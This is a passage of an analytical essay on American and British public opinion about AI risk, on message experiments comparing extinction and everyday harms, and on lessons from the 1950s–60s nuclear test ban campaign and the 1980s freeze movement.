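High "don't know" rates like the British ones suggest that many people haven't made up their minds. Other polls report no undecided respondents, which makes opinion look more settled. When CBS News (2026) asked in May whether AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, 78% said yes and 22% said no, even though most people know little about these companies.

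Annenberg's repeated interviews offer a better test. If people were inventing their answers on the spot, their spring and summer answers would be only weakly correlated. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.66 for how often people used AI, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. People's general view of AI was therefore about as stable as their reports of their own behaviour, which is a fairly good reason to take the polls seriously.

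Public opinion about AI can be stable and still mixed. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. A person can hold both beliefs, and could then support or oppose a given law depending on which one a campaign brings to mind.

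People are least certain about the details of policy. In Annenberg's spring survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but 33% were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. This somewhat supports Leicht's worry that voters who want "regulation" would be satisfied with a useless law.

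## What changes people's minds about AI risk

Americans' concern about AI jumped in 2023, but polls can't show how much ChatGPT's recent release, scientists' public warnings, and news stories about lost jobs each contributed. Researchers separate such causes with experiments that assign people at random to read different messages, so that only the message or chance can explain a difference between the groups. The experiments on AI suggest that a few minutes of reading changes people's answers slightly, and that most people find extinction a weaker reason to act than harms closer to their own lives. It is much less certain that these changes last or alter anyone's vote.

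### Headlines about catastrophe

Critics of extinction talk often argue that it distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced by ideology and gender.

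Participants in three of the groups read five headlines, each with a few opening lines. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms and a third only about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

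The table compares people who read about existential risks with people who read nothing. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would appear significant even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
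|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential disaster (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was 0.25 on a five-point scale, equivalent to a quarter of readers moving up one point and the rest not changing their answers. In the third experiment, which used a ten-point scale for the same question, the effect was 0.31 and was not statistically significant after the correction.

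Most of the evidence goes against the distraction claim, since readers of the catastrophe headlines rated AI's capability to cause immediate harms slightly higher, if anything. The exception is the −0.42 from May, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). It did not reappear in June, and Hoes and Gilardi reasonably treat the evidence as mixed. But only the May experiment had British participants, so the June result doesn't rule out distraction among British readers.

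The experiments also can't test whether concern about extinction distracts politicians, journalists and funders from other AI harms. An ordinary reader can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a minister has time for only a few AI bills, so the time she spends on extinction leaves less for hiring software.

Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They also rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is strange if one of the outcomes is the end of humanity. A ten-point scale may be too narrow to capture the difference, or few participants may have pictured extinction literally. Either way, the result is discouraging for campaigners who argue that even a small chance of extinction deserves attention because so much is at stake.

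### An hour of argument at Harvard

A longer argument might change people's minds more than a few minutes of reading headlines. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at a public event at Harvard. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views at the start and end of the event.

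About 180 people attended the event, and 89 of them answered surveys both before and after it. Their average estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same band. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

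People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more often. Of the 15 who said they had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. These groups are tiny, and the organisers asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people who had just changed their minds may have remembered knowing less than they did.

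The audience was very different from the general public, so readers can't infer from its responses how a random group of voters would react. These people chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, though that survey did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. The 33% who raised their estimate is also a share that leaves out the 40 people who answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the share falls to about 22%.

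The event also had no control group, meaning a similar audience that answered the same questions an hour apart without hearing Soares. Even so, the event almost certainly caused the shift, because little else could have changed people's answers within the hour, and people who answered carelessly the second time should have moved down about as often as up. The survey can't show whether Soares's arguments persuaded people or whether they felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even though their answers were anonymous. Such pressure would probably fade soon after the event.

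### Extinction or everyday harms

Soares believes in telling people plainly that AI could kill them, and PauseAI organises around the same danger. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is a poor way to build public pressure. Their paper came partly from the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI and wants to mobilise people about its risks. They argue that extinction fails as a message because people become defensive when reminded of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

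They admit that no experiment on AI directly supports these explanations, and the first looks doubtful. If people reliably dismissed messages about their own deaths, the catastrophe headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments should not have raised anyone's ratings. Campaigners against nuclear weapons also talked about mass death and did well. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that films such as *The Day After* moved audiences because millions of people remembered the Second World War. Those memories explain why nuclear war felt real, but nuclear war reminded people of death at least as much as AI does, so abstraction seems to be the bigger obstacle.

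Their main evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the one that would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one that would make them least likely. Under this method, called maximum difference scaling, a message scores around zero if people pick it as most motivating about as often as least motivating.

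Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, children came second, and existential risk had the lowest average. The abstract overstates this result by saying existential risk came last "across all demographics". It came last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality and mental health, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The results therefore don't divide neatly into everyday harms and catastrophes either. A message about terrorists using AI to make a weapon concerns mass death, but terrorists are a familiar threat. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence can lower its average a lot. A message about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero.

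A bigger limitation is that the scores only compare the messages with each other. Suppose all 18 messages made people more likely to sign a petition, the best by 12 percentage points and the worst by 10. Existential risk might still rank at the bottom despite being nearly as useful as jobs. The ranking would look the same if none of the messages had any effect. A control group that read nothing would distinguish these cases, but the survey didn't have one.

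People may also be bad at predicting what would move them. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run with the climate movement Extinction Rebellion, that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people said beforehand that gentle and polite messages would motivate them. In the trial, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better, as did pictures of floods close to home. The flood result fits the case for concrete harms, but if people can misjudge which tone would move them, they may also misjudge which subject would.

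In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab complained that almost nobody had studied how to do this. It has since run a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and researchers measured how willing they were to act. In the March 2026 results, on an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that share covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show whether people who had read about extinction were less likely to sign.

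Extinction has therefore ranked at or near the bottom under two methods in two countries, which is fairly good evidence that it is the wrong opening message for a campaign aimed at the average voter. The case for leading with jobs is weaker than the American ranking implies. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected that worry to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about children may be the safer choice, since all three did well.

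Hoes and Gilardi found that talking about extinction raised concern a little, and the Harvard audience moved in the direction Soares wanted, so the data don't support the stronger claim that such talk backfires. These findings are compatible with the message tests, because a person can come to believe that AI is more dangerous and still find her daughter's chatbot a better reason to write to her senator than extinction.

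The average response to a message may also be the wrong measure. A movement needs a few people who will give up their free time, and they may respond to a message that doesn't move anyone else. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved people like themselves to act. One of the receptive groups they want to mobilise, "Tech-Positive Urbanites", uses AI eagerly, fears for its own jobs and protests more than most people do. A campaign could talk about extinction to recruit organisers and about jobs or children to recruit voters, but voters will also hear what the organisers say.

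### Whether everyday worries lead to rules on frontier AI

Even if everyday harms mobilise more people, campaigners who fear extinction also need that pressure to produce the rules they want. Trippenbach and colleagues think it can, and their example is public anger over young people who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Worldwide Google searches for "AI regulation" had stayed close to zero for years, even during open letters and international summits, and rose only in August 2025, when the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine was in the news. Search data are a crude measure, as they concede, but they record what people did without a pollster prompting them.

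A law passed in response to this anger might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability for harm and protect whistleblowers. All of these would also help against catastrophic risks. But legislators could just as easily pass an age limit for chatbots and do nothing more, and Trippenbach and colleagues accept that this might happen. They agree with Leicht that a movement narrowly about AI safety would be a mistake. But Leicht also worries that people who join over one grievance won't care about the rest, which is a risk for Trippenbach and colleagues' plan.

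The two sides most need evidence on whether people recruited with a message about children will later support limits on models that no child will ever use. Researchers could recruit people this way, wait a few months, and ask them. If they were no more willing than anyone else, those who favor talking directly about extinction would have a strong argument, because ten supporters of the wrong law may help less than one supporter of the right one. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test this. They base their hope for such a shift on precedents such as the environmental movement, where worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one agenda.

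### Messengers and counter-messages

People also respond to who is speaking. The reversal between Democrats and Republicans in Pew's surveys looks like a response to elite cues, since the Trump administration has favoured the industry. But Democrats may have reacted to events rather than to politicians, and we can't tell which from the trend alone.

Experiments can isolate a messenger's effect on people's views of AI risk if they change only the messenger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a study that gave AI experts one of four texts at random: a piece by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general; Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future; or, as a baseline, a *Wired* article that avoided existential risk. Russell and Aschenbrenner differ in fame, argument and style, so a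 gap between their readers would not show that Russell's reputation made the difference. A cleaner design would give everyone the same paragraph and change only the name or party above it.

Campaigners will also have to compete with messages in favour of AI. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a consultancy's guide to winning the argument for AI in Britain, tested favourable messages on 2,004 adults in a randomised experiment. The most persuasive message was that AI would shorten waiting times and improve care in the National Health Service. People across age groups and political divides found this more persuasive than grander visions of how AI might transform society. Concrete messages apparently work for the industry as well as for its critics, so campaigners who switch from extinction to everyday life will face opponents who also talk about everyday life.

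In the United States, opponents of regulation can also argue that strict rules would let China win, which could affect whether citizens accept limits that a rival might ignore. Most of an election campaign consists of replies to the other side, so a test that shows people only the campaign's warning about AI misses the effect of those replies. A more useful test would compare people who see only the warning with people who see the warning followed by the argument about China.

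### From a survey answer to a vote or a donation

Some effects of information about AI outlast the experiment. *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*, from King's College London, reports on a study in which people worked under an algorithmic boss and read expert commentary on AI's effects on society. Days later, their views on the use of AI in government had shifted significantly. People who had been sceptical became more supportive after reading about benefits such as accuracy and consistency. Whether participants had a good or bad experience with the algorithm made no difference to their political views. This counts slightly against the theory that personal relevance changes people's minds, though working briefly under an algorithm is very different from losing a career to one.

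An effect that lasts a few days may not last until an election. Pew's national figures also give some reason to doubt that the effects build up. If each alarming headline made people even slightly more worried permanently, three years of them should have pushed the share of worried Americans well above its 2023 level, but it has hardly moved. Either the effects fade or reassuring news cancels them out.

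Votes are harder to change than survey answers because a vote covers every issue at once. Suppose a campaign reaches 100,000 voters, and a survey that afternoon finds that it made 6% of them, or 6,000 people, more worried about AI. If 3,000 are still more worried on election day, and one in fifty of them cares enough to base their vote on AI, the campaign has changed 60 votes.

Donations are a better test of commitment than survey answers because money spent on one cause can't go to another. Petitions fall in between. Hoes and Gilardi included two petition measures in their study, but in their paper they assess the distraction claim only by ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. The signatures in Social Change Lab's trial are closer to real politics, though signing took little effort.

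Researchers could measure political effects more directly by sending different messages to randomly chosen districts and comparing donations, calls to legislators and election results. Because the ballot is secret, they would have to compare whole districts instead of individuals, and they would need many districts to detect a change as small as 60 votes in 100,000.

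## The campaign against nuclear testing, 1954 to 1963

Past campaigns can show whether public worry becomes policy over several years, which experiments can't. The campaign against nuclear weapons testing is among the more encouraging for people who want rules on AI. It grew after an American test went wrong in 1954, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They signed even though each had feared that the others would gain by testing, and even though the Soviet Union was a dictatorship whose citizens could not campaign freely.

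### From the Lucky Dragon to SANE

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. The testers expected a yield of about 8 megatons and got 15, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to Burr and Montford (2003) in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents. The explosion spread dangerous levels of fallout, or radioactive debris, over about 5,000 square miles. Some fell on the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat that Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, places 85 miles from the test site. The crew fell ill and one man died.

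In Japan, a petition against hydrogen bombs that started in a Tokyo suburb collected millions of signatures. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called on all countries to stop testing. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, although its own studies had raised questions about contaminated food. President Eisenhower was less comfortable, and told his National Security Council that May, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." He suggested that accepting a moratorium would put the Russians on the spot, but the Commission and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing, and in June he decided against a ban.

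The American campaign took longer to organise. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate who lost the 1956 presidential election, had promised to seek an end to testing. Wittner, in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, credits Cousins, a magazine editor, with helping to persuade Stevenson to raise the issue. In 1957 Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, which introduced itself with a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent Americans. A later advertisement showed Benjamin Spock, the country's most famous children's doctor, frowning at a small girl. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by thousands of scientists. In May 1960 thousands of people attended a SANE rally at Madison Square Garden in New York, and 5,000 of them then marched to the United Nations.

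### Strontium-90 in children's teeth

Scientists could measure fallout, even inside a child, whereas nobody could measure the risk of nuclear war. Strontium-90, one ingredient of fallout, behaves chemically like calcium, so when it settles on pasture it passes through cows into milk and ends up in children's bones and teeth. It loses half its radioactivity in 28 years, and the crown of a tooth keeps the strontium it absorbed while forming. A milk tooth is therefore a lasting record of how much strontium-90 a baby (and, to a lesser extent, its mother) consumed.

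In December 1958 a citizens' group in St. Louis began to collect baby teeth. Volunteers handed out forms and gave children buttons that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The study had collected more than 300,000 teeth when it ended in 1970, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. The organisers' *Baby Tooth Survey original booklet* claims that the forms introduced the survey to nearly every household with children in the area, so collecting the evidence also spread the message. The US Public Health Service paid for the laboratory with a grant of $197,454.

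*Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, by Rosenthal, the head of that laboratory, presented its main results. Milk teeth from children born between 1952 and 1954 contained an average of 0.45 picocuries (a very small unit of radioactivity) of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. The front teeth of St. Louis children averaged 2.19 for births in 1956, 3.46 for births in 1958 and 10.6 at the peak in late 1963 and early 1964. Back teeth peaked at 14.6.

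Rosenthal also found a simple relationship between teeth and cow's milk:

strontium-90 in tooth = K × strontium-90 in milk

Both amounts are per gram of calcium, and K was 0.63 for front teeth. About 32% of a front tooth's crown forms before birth, when the mother's body screens out most of the strontium. The other 68% forms afterwards, when a bottle-fed baby screens out very little. Rosenthal estimated that the shares getting past the body's screening were 0.18 before birth and 0.8 afterwards. He multiplied the first by 1.6 to allow for the strontium in the rest of the mother's diet. His estimates give (0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18) + (0.68 × 0.8) ≈ 0.64, close to the 0.63 he measured.

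Milk also provided evidence much sooner than teeth. Popular accounts, such as the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*, report that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. This figure can't have influenced the treaty, because the children born in 1963 didn't start losing their baby teeth until about 1969. Before the treaty, campaigners had lower figures from older children's teeth and readings from milk, which reached a monthly average of 38 picocuries in St. Louis in June 1963.

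Eisenhower announced his decision to suspend tests in August 1958, before the tooth survey began, so the survey could only have influenced the later debate. This casts doubt on the Missouri Encyclopedia's claim that grassroots activism and the survey probably contributed to the decision, although activism may have done so.

These readings showed that the children had been exposed to fallout, but not that it had made them ill. The original study never followed up their health, and Rosenthal acknowledged that nobody knew what such levels would do to them. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study, which tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Parents sent in their children's teeth without any such estimate. Campaigners who fear extinction from AI have no comparable measurement to publish, which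 is one of Leicht's reasons for doubting that a movement could measure its progress.

### What Americans told pollsters

Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, reviewed 42 national polls, 18 state polls and one poll of elites, and concluded that fear of fallout mostly didn't turn Americans against testing. Americans opposed stopping their country's tests unilaterally but supported an agreement under which the Soviet Union would stop too. Campaigners tended to confuse these two opinions.

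| Date | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Go ahead with hydrogen bomb tests? | 71% yes | Graham |
| 1955 and 1956 | Should the United States stop its hydrogen bomb tests? | 80% no | Graham |
| 1955 and 1956 | Stop if all countries agree to stop? | about 65% in favour | Graham |
| Late 1959 | Continue the moratorium then in force? | 77% yes | Boyer |
| September 1961 | Resume American tests after the Soviet Union has resumed? | 89% in favour | Graham |

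Graham reconstructed the 65% figure by adding two groups. Fifteen per cent of the public wanted the United States to stop testing regardless of what other countries did. Of the 80% who didn't, 62% said that an agreement by all countries to stop would be a good idea, which is about 50% of the public. This support existed before Stevenson campaigned on the issue and before SANE was founded. Graham also claims that the moratorium had little public support, which is hard to reconcile with the 77% that Boyer cites. The moratorium was informal but mutual, so people may have seen it as a kind of agreement.

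The campaign was much better at informing people. The share of Americans who could say something accurate about fallout rose from 17% in 1955 to 56% in 1961, the largest increase Graham found on any nuclear issue. By 1957, 52% thought fallout was dangerous. But in most polls from 1958 to 1963, only about 10% to 20% of the public gave fallout as their reason for wanting tests to stop or for supporting a treaty. When pollsters asked open questions about the most important problem or election issue, between 1% and 5% named nuclear testing.

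Testing therefore had low salience, much like AI in recent polls, but Boyer reports that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959. The test ban may have gained support because people saw it as a step away from war, and SANE's first advertisement had presented it partly that way.

Graham's distinction between stopping alone and stopping together also matters for polls about AI. A poll question about a pause could mislead campaigners in the same way if it doesn't specify whether China would pause too.

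### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was suspending nuclear tests, which put pressure on the United States to do the same. In April the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned a panel of advisers that the country could lose allies such as Japan, West Germany and Britain if it refused arms control. He asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". On 22 August Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries carried out last-minute tests in the autumn and then stopped.

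This is fairly strong evidence that public pressure influenced an elected government. Eisenhower had rejected a ban in 1954, and the records of his government's meetings connect the later change to concern about the country's reputation. But his officials worried mostly about foreign opinion. Most American voters were content for testing to continue unless the Soviet Union stopped.

Eisenhower also had other reasons to halt testing. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told him that the United States would be ahead in nearly all classes of weapon by the end of the year, and that a ban would preserve important advantages. That summer, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect most tests. Wittner calls growing public concern "a key factor" behind the moratorium, which seems right if it is understood as one key factor among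 several.

Opinion also limited what the United States could propose. In January 1959 John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested banning atmospheric tests and allowing underground ones until the powers could agree on how to verify a wider ban. Dulles refused because the Russians could then walk out of the talks and leave Washington with all the blame. Eisenhower made a similar offer three months later, and the Soviet Union rejected it in favour of a complete ban.

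The moratorium ended during a crisis over Berlin. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the next spring. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, President Kennedy's advisers had feared that the Soviet Union was already testing underground in secret. Together, the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Seven years of protest had not been enough to stop either government from testing once it thought its rival might gain an advantage.

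### The treaty and the campaign to ratify it

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 renewed American and Soviet interest in a test ban. The main obstacle was inspection. American officials wanted teams to visit Soviet territory after suspicious tremors, because they doubted that instruments could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three visits a year. The Kennedy administration had regarded eight to ten as enough, though Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

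Cousins helped keep the talks going. Pope John XXIII had asked him to see Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican, and Kennedy used the visit to tell Khrushchev that he sincerely wanted a treaty. Cousins met Khrushchev for more than three hours in December 1962 and for six hours the following April, when he persuaded Khrushchev that the dispute over inspections was an honest misunderstanding. He then urged Kennedy to give a conciliatory speech and wrote a draft that Kennedy's speechwriter drew on. Kennedy delivered the speech at American University on 10 June 1963. Cousins had this access partly because he led a movement, but he was also a well-connected editor. His private diplomacy was closer to an inside strategy than to mass pressure.

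In July Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a treaty that left out underground tests. This made the inspections unnecessary, and the three governments signed 21 days after their talks opened in Moscow, according to the diplomatic history archive ADST (2016).

Kennedy still needed the Senate to approve a treaty. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, had argued that only tests "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. Burr and Montford judge that the Chiefs could have defeated a treaty by testifying against it. The Chiefs agreed to support it after Kennedy met their conditions, which covered further testing and better monitoring of other countries.

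Kennedy also organised public support for his own policy by forming a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban. Cousins planned the committee's campaign with White House officials and congressional leaders, and he debated the physicist Edward Teller, the treaty's best-known opponent, on television. On 24 September 1963 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

In this last stage, leaders and the public clearly influenced each other. But about two-thirds of Americans had supported a mutual ban for years, so the committee probably made an existing majority visible to senators rather than creating one. College-educated Americans seem to have followed their leaders more closely than others did. According to Graham, they were keener on testing than the general public until Eisenhower changed his position in 1957, and then became keener on a ban.

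Graham blames the campaigners for the treaty's narrowness. He argues that their focus on fallout and moratoriums hid the strong support for a mutual ban, and that Kennedy learned of this support only after he had decided to settle for a limited treaty. The second half of his argument is hard to accept, because a president with better polls might have agreed to fewer inspections but would still have had to win over the Joint Chiefs and find a number of inspections that Khrushchev would accept.

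### What moved Moscow

Lawrence Wittner, whose three-volume history of the disarmament movement makes the fullest case for public influence, thinks protest changed policy in many countries. The publisher's description of his *Resisting the Bomb* says officials tried to repress and contain popular protest before they finally accommodated it. A Wilson Center summary of one of his talks says he credits public pressure with two American decisions, Eisenhower's moratorium and Kennedy's signature on the treaty. The bookseller SlugBooks' description of *The Struggle Against the Bomb* says antinuclear activity inside Communist countries also put pressure on officials, but it doesn't identify any decision that this pressure changed. A mostly sympathetic reviewer, in the New Politics review *An Intellectual Activist*, thinks Wittner sometimes overstates the movement's successes, though the reviewer's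 example is the Cuban crisis.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives more credit to scientists. He argues that Soviet physicists who met Western colleagues at conferences took arguments for a test ban back to their leaders, so ideas could reach the Kremlin without a public campaign. At the Geneva meeting of 1958, the two sides' scientists showed they could agree on technical questions. But scientific advice could not overcome Khrushchev's suspicion of inspectors. After talks on inspection failed, he told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspection worked for governments that wanted to send in spies. He admitted in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

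Strategic interest explains more of the Soviet decision. Soviet leaders feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons, and disliked an American plan for a nuclear fleet shared with European allies. American diplomats had guessed in 1958 that Soviet leaders saw a test ban as a way to stop other countries from building a bomb while giving up fairly little themselves. An article in The New York Review of Books argues that the same pressure that led Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba later led him to accept the treaty, after five years of insisting that he would never sign a partial ban. The treaty also required few concessions from him, because he could continue testing underground and didn't have to admit inspectors.

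Foreign opinion still mattered, but Moscow often used it against its rivals. The Soviet suspension of testing in March 1958 embarrassed the United States. In 1963 the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the only country "refusing to cooperate on this highly emotional subject". If Harriman was right, public fear of testing made the treaty more valuable to Khrushchev, because refusing to sign would embarrass China only if people cared about the issue.

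When foreign opinion conflicted with Soviet interests, however, the Soviet government followed its interests. It broke the moratorium in 1961 despite years of campaigning against tests, and accepted limits on testing again when a treaty could help it against China and West Germany. The case is therefore only weak evidence that public pressure can make an authoritarian government give up something it wants. At most, it shows that campaigners abroad can make an agreement more attractive to a government that already has some reason to sign.

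### Underground, and outside the treaty

The treaty ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, which was a success for public health, but it did much less to slow the arms race. The physicist Bernard Feld called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster". Boyer notes that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before. That comparison makes the treaty look worse than it was, because the earlier period included a testing moratorium of almost three years. Still, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, testing continued underground for three more decades, and some of the explosions were 50 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

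Public pressure faded as fallout declined. A student peace group whose conferences had attracted hundreds of delegates drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. The share of Americans who named war as the most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965. Boyer gives several reasons for the decline, including better relations with Moscow. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* also links the loss of popular pressure to the end of public concern about fallout. Governments had stopped the tests whose fallout people could detect in their milk and continued the others, a close precedent for Leicht's fear that crude rules would push dangerous AI development out of sight. A new mass movement against nuclear weapons did not appear until around 1980.

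France and China never signed the treaty. More than 100 other countries did, but most had no nuclear weapons to test, so their signatures are weak evidence that rivals will comply. China's response is better evidence, because Kennedy's advisers had hoped that a treaty would raise international pressure on it to stop its nuclear programme. Ray Cline, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, had predicted in 1962 that China would carry on, and it exploded its first bomb 14 months after the treaty was signed. It conducted another 22 atmospheric tests, the last in 1980. France, a democracy, conducted 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific and did not stop them until 1974.

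Rosenthal's milk readings suggest that fallout from French and Chinese tests reached people in countries that had stopped testing. Strontium-90 in St. Louis milk fell quickly after 1964, then levelled off at about 9 picocuries from 1967. It was declining more slowly than radioactive decay alone would predict, and Rosenthal took this as a sign that new strontium was still entering the environment. The French and Chinese tests would account for at least some of that strontium.

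## The nuclear freeze and the European peace movements, 1979 to 1987

A new movement against nuclear weapons grew as relations between the United States and the Soviet Union worsened around 1980. Americans campaigned for a freeze on nuclear arms, and West Europeans tried to keep new American missiles out of their countries. Both campaigns failed to achieve these aims. Yet in 1987 the two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated the missiles that Europeans had marched against. The Soviet Union, still a dictatorship, gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed to the treaty.

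### A demand most Americans already accepted

Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed the freeze at a meeting of peace groups in December 1979. The groups already wanted the United States, on its own, to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that the great majority of Americans would agree with them if the halt also applied to the Soviet Union. Polls in the 1950s had shown the same pattern on nuclear testing. Her proposal asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It left existing arsenals alone, because she thought the two sides were roughly equal and could negotiate reductions later.

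Claudia Kemper, a contributor to *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021), argues that the word "freeze" united people who agreed on little else. It named an obvious first step, and supporters could add their own complaints about Washington. The movement drew in pacifists, physicists, nurses, school administrators, most large churches and 25 national labour unions. The organisers also worked hard to look respectable. They turned down offers of an East Coast office and put their headquarters in St. Louis. They planned to win over peace groups first, then interest groups and middle America, and to enter elections last.

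Supporters in western Massachusetts put a nuclear freeze on the ballot in November 1980. It won in 59 of 62 towns, in the same election that made Ronald Reagan president on a promise of higher military spending. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. On 12 June that year, a rally in New York drew between 750,000 and a million people, by the International Disarmament Institute's estimate. It was the largest in American history at the time. That autumn, ten states, Washington DC and 37 cities and counties voted on a freeze, which lost only in Arizona and three of the local contests. About 18 million people voted, 60% in favour, according to the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico.

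These results probably overstate how much people cared. Ranney (1983) calculated that turnout on the freeze questions averaged 37.6%, against 40.2% for all of that year's referendums. Different states voted on different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the freeze clearly didn't bring out many extra voters. The votes were also only advisory. Ballotpedia's *Rhode Island Freeze on Production and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons, Proposal 10* reproduces one question, which asked whether the president should propose a "mutual, and verifiable" freeze to the Soviet Union. A voter could say yes and still vote for a candidate who wanted more missiles. In polls from 1982 and 1983, an average of 72% supported a freeze, but Kemper notes that Americans also supported more military spending.

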